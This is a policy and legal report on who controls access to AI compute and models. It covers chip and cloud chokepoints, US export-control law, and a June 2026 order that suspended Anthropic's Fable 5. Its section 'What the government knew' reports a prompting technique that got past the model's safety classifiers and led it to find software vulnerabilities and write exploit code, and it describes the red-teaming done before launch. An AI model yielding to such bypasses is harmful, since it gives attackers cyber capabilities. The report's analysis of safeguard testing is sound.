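# Who may set, and who may contest, the rules of access to shared AI compute and models

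## What shared AI compute and model access are, and what makes an access rule binding

Shared AI compute is AI computing capacity used by parties other than its owner, such as servers rented from a cloud company, public supercomputers, or facilities that several states pool. Model access means the use of an AI model, either over the internet through the company that runs it or by holding a copy of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. An access rule sets who may use such a resource, for what purposes, and on what conditions. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Because the company could not tell which users were foreign, it switched the models off for every customer worldwide.

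### Four points at which access can close

A hospital that wants to use a large AI model needs chips, a data centre to house them, and either a company willing to process its requests or a copy of the model's weights that it can run itself. The hospital can be refused any of these, usually by a different party in each case.

Running or training a large model can take hundreds or thousands of specialised processors, and very few firms make them. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A government with jurisdiction over such a firm can forbid a sale, as the United States has done for advanced chips bound for China since October 2022. A ban limits the data centres a buyer can build in future but does not affect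 those already running, and a smuggled chip still works for whoever holds it. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip of 2023 that serves as the common unit). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

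Most users rent time on chips from a cloud company instead of buying them, and the company's data centres serve many customers at once. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, explain that "public cloud" uses "public" as in "public house", not as in "public sector". The company can close a customer's account. The government whose law governs the company can order it to do so, and so can the government of the territory where the data centre stands. Customers who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists rented cloud capacity, along with smuggling, among the quick ways around a chip ban.

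Remote use of a model often depends on a cloud firm as well as the model's developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic acquire almost all their computing from cloud firms, so either the developer or the cloud firm may be able to stop a hospital's request. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that in June, customers who reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the developer and not on the platforms.

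Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs, which anyone may then download and run.

The last two points differ mainly in how quickly access can end. A remote model answers each request on machines its provider controls, so the provider can end access by no longer answering. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and by the next morning the models were unavailable. Nobody can do the same to a file on a user's own disk, because the maker takes no part in the computation. But the file is useless without hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding the model would take the memory of about 35 H100 chips. A state that has the weights but no machines still depends on a cloud company.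 Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states, meaning those that rely on foreign chips, cloud or models, to keep lawfully obtained weights together with the capacity to run them. They estimate that such capacity, for government and critical services, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would secure the model a state already has, but give it no claim on the next one, which the developer or its government may decide not to release.

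### Where the computing is, and who owns it

Epoch AI calculated in October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and whatever the companies rent abroad. The 72 and 71 per cent shares are close only by coincidence, because American companies also run data centres in other countries and firms outside the five own chips in the United States.

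Woodward and Rogoyski cite a third figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank: the United States and China together account for about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries.

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues searched the websites of the six largest cloud companies and listed every "region", or cluster of data centres, that a customer could choose. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 30 of those countries had a region with the processors that AI needs. China's lead over the United States, 27 such regions to 22, meant little because the census did not count the chips in each region, and eight American regions offered the H100 while no Chinese region did. The distribution can also change quickly. The United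 Arab Emirates had three regions, none with AI processors, but by mid-2026 it had a framework agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

The Emirates hosts data centres, but this has not given it control over what runs in them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the chips there are still American, that US law still applies, and that the government accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The pattern is common. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects that the Center for a New American Security tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

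Strong countries also depend on others. The United States relies on Asian factories for fabrication, memory and packaging, and South Korea's memory makers rely on imported machinery and chemicals. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) calls this "asymmetric interdependence" and warns against the word "supremacy", because control over one bottleneck does not remove the others. A second chip designer, for instance, adds little safety if both designers use the same foundry. The dependence is still unequal, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

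### How a hub becomes a means of pressure

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, traces the idea that economic dependence gives political power to the economist Albert Hirschman. In 1945 he described how a large state steers trade towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates. Hirschman considered pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines the shape of whole networks. Most writers on AI access now borrow Farrell and Newman's account.

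Networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs for commercial reasons. Newcomers tend to join where many others already are, because a service with more users is worth more to each of them and a central intermediary costs less than many separate links. Hubs then become harder to leave, because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. SWIFT, the service banks use to send one another payment instructions, grew this way. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared becoming dependent on one New York bank's system. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Its founders wanted cheaper and safer messages and did not have coercion in mind, but the state with jurisdiction over a hub can compel the people who run it.

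Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. It can make the hub hand over information about those who pass through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could see every inmate. It can also make the hub shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic law and institutions, and the second requirement is important to their argument. The United States and its European allies could use bank messaging in both ways, so long as they agreed. Much of the internet's traffic and business ran through American companies and exchange points, and the United States could oblige firms to hand over data, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand another country's removal.

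Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the liberal theorists whose work on interdependence Farrell and Newman set out to correct, expected networks to have several hubs and the inequalities among them to shrink over time. In AI computing, however, the American companies' share has so far grown.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the scheme to AI with one change, treating "a handful of products" and the cloud that serves them as the hub, rather than a network. This change weakens the analogy more than they acknowledge. A bank stays with SWIFT because other banks use it, but a hospital gains little from other hospitals using the same model. AI is concentrated because chips and training are expensive. A customer turned away by one provider can therefore switch to another much more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT, provided that a company under a different government offers a comparable model. The fewer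 such alternatives there are, the stronger the chokepoint. Woodward and Rogoyski's forecast that coercion encourages users to leave, and that repeated coercion speeds this up, also assumes that such alternatives exist.

The comparison is reversed for institutions. In June 2026 the United States found a legal way in its export control law to deny access to AI models, though lawyers still argue over how well that law fits. Monitoring is also possible, because a company that serves a model remotely receives everything its users type. Anthropic kept customers' data from Fable 5, one of the two models, for 30 days to detect attempts to get round the safeguards. A government with the right powers could ask for those records. The maker of an open-weight model that runs on users' own machines would have no such records to provide, because it never receives the data.

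### Being able to exclude and being entitled to

The power to exclude is the practical ability to stop someone from using a resource. Legal authority is the legal standing to forbid that use, so that somebody has a legal duty to comply. Legitimacy is the quality that gives people subject to a rule-maker reason to accept its rules, beyond fear of sanction. The three tend to occur together, which is why people in these disputes so often argue from one to another, but each can occur alone.

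A ransomware gang that encrypts a health service's computers can lock out their users, but it has no legal right to do so, and its victims have no reason except fear to accept its terms. In 2022, one such campaign led Costa Rica's government to declare a national emergency.

An access rule can have legal authority without being effective or accepted. If an Nvidia processor is smuggled into a Chinese data centre without a licence, the American licensing rule still applies to it under American law, but the processor keeps working for people who plainly do not accept the rule. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note more broadly that a state may write laws for computers on foreign soil, but enforcing them is difficult and other states may contest them.

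The nearest recent case of legitimacy without the other two is Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine*, a report for the Hudson Institute, discusses the encyclical, which sets out to discredit "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Many people have reasons to heed a pope that have nothing to do with sanctions, but he cannot close a data centre or give a legal order to the company that runs one. The example is imperfect because an encyclical offers principles and not an access rule, but it does show that someone can have moral standing without being able to cut off access.

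"Binding" can refer to any of the three. A rule is legally binding when whoever issues it has authority over the party it addresses, even if the rule shuts out someone else. The June order addressed one American company. Washington had no legal authority over a bank in Paris that used the company's models, and didn't need it, because the company controlled the bank's access. Most access rules work this way, with the state exercising authority over an intermediary that has power over the users. For users, the rule is simply a fact about what they can access, and they often have no contractual remedy against the provider.

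A company that obeys an access rule may still doubt that it has any reason to accept it. Anthropic complied with what its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called a legal directive. The statement also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this process had not met that standard. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the test for any system of graded access is who draws the lines, by what published criteria, and what recourse those on the wrong side have.

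### An invented case: one data centre, five claims

Suppose a company from state P runs a data centre in state H. States R and S, which are at war with each other, both rent capacity there. State T, at peace with everyone, runs its hospitals on the same service. R now demands that the company cut S off. Five parties might claim to set the rules: the company, P, H, T, and the two belligerents, counted as one because their claims mirror each other.

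- The company holds the accounts and the switch, and its contracts already contain terms of use. It can act within minutes, before any government has drafted a letter.
- State P has jurisdiction over the company, and its export licences may also cover the chips. It can give orders about a building in a country where it has no police.
- State H has the building, the power supply and the staff on its territory. It can shut the site down. It cannot keep the service going by itself if the company withdraws the model or P refuses replacement chips.
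- R and S are paying customers, and each wants the other out. Neither has legal authority over the company or over H, but both have armed forces.
- State T has no jurisdiction over anyone involved and no switch. Its claim rests on the fact that its patients will bear the consequences of a rule that others make.

T could lose access even if P's order targets only R. Suppose P orders the company in H to exclude R and every R national, wherever they live. The company must then check its customers' nationality, and in June Anthropic had no reliable way to do that in real time. If the company has none either, the quickest way to comply is to turn the service off, and T's hospitals lose it along with the armies. If T had downloaded an open-weight model and bought machines to run it, its hospitals would have kept access despite the dispute over the data centre, although P could still refuse to sell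 it more chips.

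## How far a state's export controls reach: the US order of June 2026

In the invented case, state P gave its order to a company, and hospitals in state T, over which P had no authority, lost the service. International law limits which people and events abroad a state may regulate, and the state's own statutes limit what its officials may order. The order that Anthropic received in June 2026 is hard to fault under international law because it bound an American company, but it is easy to question under American law. Some older US chip controls have a fairly clear basis in American law, but foreign governments have long disputed the US government's right to regulate foreign companies in this way.

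### When a state may regulate what happens abroad

Lawyers distinguish a state's authority to apply its law to particular people, things or events ("jurisdiction to prescribe") from its authority to enforce that law, for example by sending police or inspectors ("jurisdiction to enforce"). A state can enforce its law on foreign soil only if the government there agrees. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927. American law therefore still applies to a chip smuggled into China, but American agents cannot go in and remove it without China's consent.

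To regulate something abroad, a state needs a recognised link to it. The least controversial link is territory, which covers whatever happens within the state's borders. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Some states, most prominently the United States, also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. In 1945 an American court applied US competition law on this basis to an agreement that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad. Under the protective principle, a state may also punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or basic functions, such as spying or forging its currency.

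The United States can stop a crate at an American port because the port is on its territory, and no government objects to that. The dispute is over control of goods that have already left. US rules also cover a "reexport", which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer", which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. At that stage the seller and buyer may both be Malaysian companies, and the sale's only connection with the United States may be that the goods came from there. International law gives a nationality to people, companies and ships, but not to goods.

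In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe by forbidding foreign subsidiaries of American firms, and foreign firms that manufactured under American licences, to supply the project. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and a Dutch court ordered a Texan company's Dutch subsidiary to deliver what it had sold. The administration lifted the ban that November.

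American officials usually defend such rules on grounds of security. This defense extends the protective principle from acts like espionage to ordinary sales that might one day help a foreign army, which could include almost any sale of an advanced chip. In practice, officials seldom need to win this argument, because a foreign company that ignores a US rule risks losing its supply of American goods, and most prefer to comply.

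### The American tools, from lists to letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and most of its present powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most of its rules apply to items, meaning commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means only the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This narrow definition hardly matters for chips, which are plainly items, but it became the main difficulty in June 2026.

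The basic tool is the Commerce Control List, a published list that gives each sensitive product a number, which determines the destinations where exports need a licence. BIS sorts AI chips largely by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

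Deemed exports extend the controls to people inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law counts this as an export to India. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, explains that the rule does not treat citizens and permanent residents as foreign, and that it applies only when the company "releases" technology or source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Giving someone object code, the version that a machine executes, is not a deemed export. The rule has a sound territorial basis, because the release happens on American soil. But it assumes that whatever a person learns travels to the country of their passport, which is doubtful.

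The foreign direct product rule is the US export control that reaches furthest abroad. It covers goods that a foreign company makes abroad using certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. Since nearly every advanced chip factory has American equipment, a processor designed in Shenzhen and made in Taiwan can need a US licence. The United States used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and later applied it to AI chips in general. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened it again, mainly for the machines that make chips. The Europeans rejected the same claim in 1982, when it covered far less of the world's trade.

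Other controls depend on where the buyer is headquartered. International law treats a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Beijing as Singaporean for most purposes, but the chip rules treat it as Chinese. In September 2025 BIS extended a similar approach to its blacklists, so that restrictions on a listed company would also apply to firms in which it owned half or more. Six weeks later, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) suspended that extension until November 2026.

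The last tool is the is-informed letter, with which Commerce tells one company that specified transfers now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS usually writes privately to an exporter of chips or chipmaking machines about particular Chinese customers, and that a public rule often follows. Nvidia received one of these letters in 2025. A letter takes effect at once, with no chance for the public or the company to comment first.

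### Two rules for AI chips

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, combined most of these tools and divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect refusal. Every other country, including NATO members such as Poland, had a national quota worth about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with extra allowances for buyers that met security conditions. Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad, but could then put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

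The rule also put AI models on the control list for the first time. The new entry covered the weights of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about twelve days, though in practice they would take several times longer. Open-weight models were exempt. A companion direct product rule covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US export controls, so a laboratory in Warsaw could in principle have needed a US licence to send its own model to Brazil.

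None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce did not complete the formal steps for another eighteen months, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found the text still in the federal code in mid-2026. This made planning awkward for dependent states, because Washington could have revived the quotas just by deciding to enforce them.

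The rule on H200-class chips, by contrast, loosened a ban. The H200 is a later Nvidia chip with the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny any application to sell one to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The applicant must also list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, since a chip in one company's building can serve customers anywhere.

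The presumption of denial still holds for a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, so a firm in Shanghai can have its application considered on the merits while its branch in Singapore can expect a refusal. It also holds for shipments that start outside the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. Besides allowing the laboratory test, the detour turns a sale between two foreign places into an export from American soil, where nobody disputes US jurisdiction. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that Nvidia had since stopped selling licensed H200s.

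### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that asked AI developers to voluntarily show the government powerful new models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. (HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, which conflicts with Anthropic's own timeline.) Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

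Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter of 12 June, and Bloomberg published its text four days later. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Harvard Law Review notes that the EAR defines a foreign person broadly, as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States and any entity not incorporated there. Two law firms, HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane (2026), say Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

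Sorting users at login would not have been enough even if Anthropic had known their nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many companies had built the models into sales platforms, coding tools and software agents that send requests automatically. A request from an American company's server could come from a Canadian employee. Anthropic would have had to know who was behind each request, and most of its customers had no system for passing on that information.

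A Commerce Department letter of 26 June partly restored access to Mythos 5. Commerce had evaluated what the letter called "diversion risks" and decided that adequate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organisations on an attached list could use the model again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the requirement, Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported, and all other restrictions stayed in force. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, for a short list of known users, while Fable 5, the model built for the public, remained unavailable. This makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who was using the system. It is harder to explain by a concern about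 Fable 5's safeguards in particular, since Commerce could as easily have given trusted organisations access to Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. He had already noted in the second letter that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic's own list includes earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports on serious bypasses, and computing capacity for government testing. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy during the dispute to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship. If it now collects that data, a future order against foreign nationals need not switch a model off for Americans, so the government will have less reason to hold back from issuing one.

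### What the government knew

The dispute over the facts began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

No full statement of the government's reasons is public. The letter of 12 June gave Anthropic no specifics, and the company said that day that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The fullest account comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him at length. He said that a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. He called the result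 of the bypass the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said the administration imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. According to 9to5Mac, Axios also reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop the models' release beforehand.

On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld nothing that a foreign attacker could not get elsewhere, including from Moonshot, a Chinese company that a letter from Commerce could not bind.

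These tests come from the party that had the most to gain from them, and they concern only one report. The government also has a better argument than Sacks's phrase about a cyber weapon. Anthropic says the model underneath Fable 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. A minor bypass of Haiku gives access only to Haiku, but an official who saw a minor bypass of Fable had reason to ask what a determined attacker might reach next, and could not know the answer on a Friday afternoon.

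Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety, and it replied that the Amazon technique fell within that margin, well short of the dangerous abilities. Before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal bypass, one that would open up a broad range of attacks. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the researchers had done than about how well a small failure predicts a large one. Anthropic later trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. The repair took less than three weeks, which favours Anthropic's view that the fault was narrow. It also lends some support to Sacks, since the administration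 had reportedly asked for a repair, among other things, before it sent the letter.

Questions about the government's motive complicate the case. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. When the controls ended, Fortune (2026) quoted Lutnick as writing that the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That is a much looser test than the risk of foreign military espionage, which was the letter's legal basis.

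On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked for the evidence. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they put twelve questions to Lutnick, including whether Commerce had assessed other models against the same standard, who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria would lead Commerce to lift the requirement. They requested a reply by 26 June, the day of the partial exemption.

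### Whether using a model is an export

Two provisions supported the letter, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or be used for a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

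The military-intelligence provision fits the concern behind the order but not the order's breadth. A model that can find unknown software flaws would interest Chinese or Russian intelligence, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports such a concern. But the licence requirement also covered people with no apparent link to those services, such as a dentist in Lisbon. Commerce might answer that only a worldwide rule could keep those services out, because accounts are easy to share and locations easy to disguise. The second letter's reference to "diversion risks" suggests this reasoning. But the same reasoning could extend almost any of the EAR's country-specific controls to the whole world.

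Section 4817 has no such list of countries, but it requires interagency review and public notice before the government identifies a technology as emerging. The House members asked whether Commerce had met these requirements. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait. In any case, Congress has exempted BIS from the ordinary federal duty to consult the public on its rules, which is how the H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. Speed alone would probably not have invalidated the order.

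Both provisions, however, apply only if someone is exporting an item. A user of Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model stays on a server. Whether anything left the country depends on what the item was, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

- **The weights.** They are the clearest case of controlled technology, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights would have applied to Anthropic's foreign staff who work with them, some of whom the company would have needed in order to repair the fault.
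- **The answers.** An answer does reach the user, and one that contained working attack code might be information necessary for developing a controlled product. That could justify a ban on certain answers. But Commerce named the two models in its letter, with no reference to outputs or to the controlled products they might help someone build.
- **Access to the running model.** This matches what Commerce ordered, and it has the least support in the regulations.

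The control list offered no better route, because its entry for closed weights covered only the weights and would not have reached customers either. That entry was still on the books in June 2026, though unenforced. Harvard Law Review wrongly assumes it had been removed in May 2025.

Commerce's past advice is the strongest evidence against the order. BIS (2009), an opinion for a company that asked about cloud computing, found that the service of providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider ships nothing to the user. It concluded that the provider "is not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". Anthropic's inability to tell foreign users from American ones in 2026 was thus consistent with advice that had stood for seventeen years. A 2011 opinion dealt with foreign employees who maintain a cloud company's servers. BIS's *Advisory Opinion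 on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to finished programs that customers run online without downloading, and found no export of software.

The opinions leave the government some room. The company that asked in 2009 told BIS that it could not see what its customers ran. Anthropic sees every request, inspects it with classifiers, and composes the answer itself, so its service is closer to consulting than to renting out machines. BIS said in the 2014 opinion that such a service might export technology even if it exports no software. The 2009 opinion also warned that different facts could lead to different duties, and it noted a separate restriction under which Americans may not knowingly give direct help to certain foreign missile or chemical and biological weapons programmes, even through a service that exports nothing. That restriction depends on the provider's nationality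 and does not require a controlled item. It would not have covered cyberattacks by ordinary users, but it shows how a legislature or agency could regulate AI services directly instead of describing them as exports.

Harvard Law Review considers another argument open to Commerce, that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly, and the EAR still excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it.

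The essay's further defence, that the EAR exempts software already in wide circulation, is less convincing. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them had a copy. Anthropic would have trouble claiming that it had already distributed the model widely while also arguing that it had never transferred it to anyone. The exemption would suit an open-weight model much better.

Sanctions law was no easy substitute for export controls. The Treasury already forbids some cloud services to Russia under the president's emergency economic powers, which cover transactions as well as goods. But Congress barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which might well include an AI model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an is-informed letter. Anthropic did not take any of these arguments to court, but a customer with staff in Canada did. Commerce withdrew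 the order a week after the customer sued.

### From one company's letter to a general rule

Congress was already considering the gap before June. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled items where foreign use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still not law in late November. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence act, Eastland reports. As introduced, one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences for China.

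Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it used in June. The bill alone is weak evidence of this, because legislators often write bills to settle a doubt or confirm an existing power. The evidence is stronger because BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently believing it needed one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

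BIS then went ahead without it. Its interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, controls remote access to computing power but not to models. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip restrictions by renting capacity in third countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a licence. An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content.

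The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips. If an operator in Malaysia begins renting its machines to a Chinese-owned company above the threshold, BIS treats this as an in-country transfer that needs American permission, even if the operator is wholly Malaysian and had no part in importing the chips. Malaysia has jurisdiction over such an operator by both territory and nationality, while the United States bases its claim on the origin of the hardware and the headquarters of the tenant's parent company. Exports of the chips themselves to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences unless the recipient has an American parent.

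This rule has a firmer basis in American law than the June letter, because it covers something that is clearly an item, a chip in an identifiable building. It is also public, sets a numerical threshold, and came with 60 days for comment, although the comment period closes two months after the rule took effect. WilmerHale still doubts that the Export Control Reform Act supports all of it, since the activity that triggers the licence requirement is a service, and BIS had long said that services lay outside its rules. The rule does not settle whether using a model to answer a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. BIS added a power to send is-informed letters about data centres, but for a model that runs on American servers, Commerce would again have to rely on the reasoning it used against Anthropic.

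## Access for trusted partners only

The Commerce Department's second letter to Anthropic, on 26 June 2026, came with a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to Quartz (2026). Everyone else had to wait. A list like this grants access by status. A ban on a particular use, such as writing attack code, applies to all users, and they can read it and work out what they may do. With a list, a person's plans matter less than whether their organisation appears on it, so the power lies with whoever writes it. People left off will want to know who that is, what criteria they applied, how long the restriction will last and who could reconsider it.

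### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the first letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cybersecurity abilities. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, then "collaborate" with it to select the trusted partners that get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that in May Trump had walked away from a draft with a 90-day window, and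 that an early unsigned version would have made the review compulsory.

The order therefore requires the developer and the government to write the list together, but it sets no procedure for disagreements. If a developer wants to admit a hospital group and officials object, the developer could still go ahead because it controls the accounts, though few companies would have felt safe doing so after 12 June.

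The only published criterion is the purpose of early access, which is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. That could cover almost any bank, utility or software company, and it does not help in choosing between two banks. A separate provision requires the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but these organisations have no right to a place in the scheme.

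The 30-day limit applies only to the head start of the government, which is in effect the first trusted partner. It counts back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not from the public release. The order does not restrict how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it.

The order has no appeal process. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a utility left off the list would have to sue under some other law.

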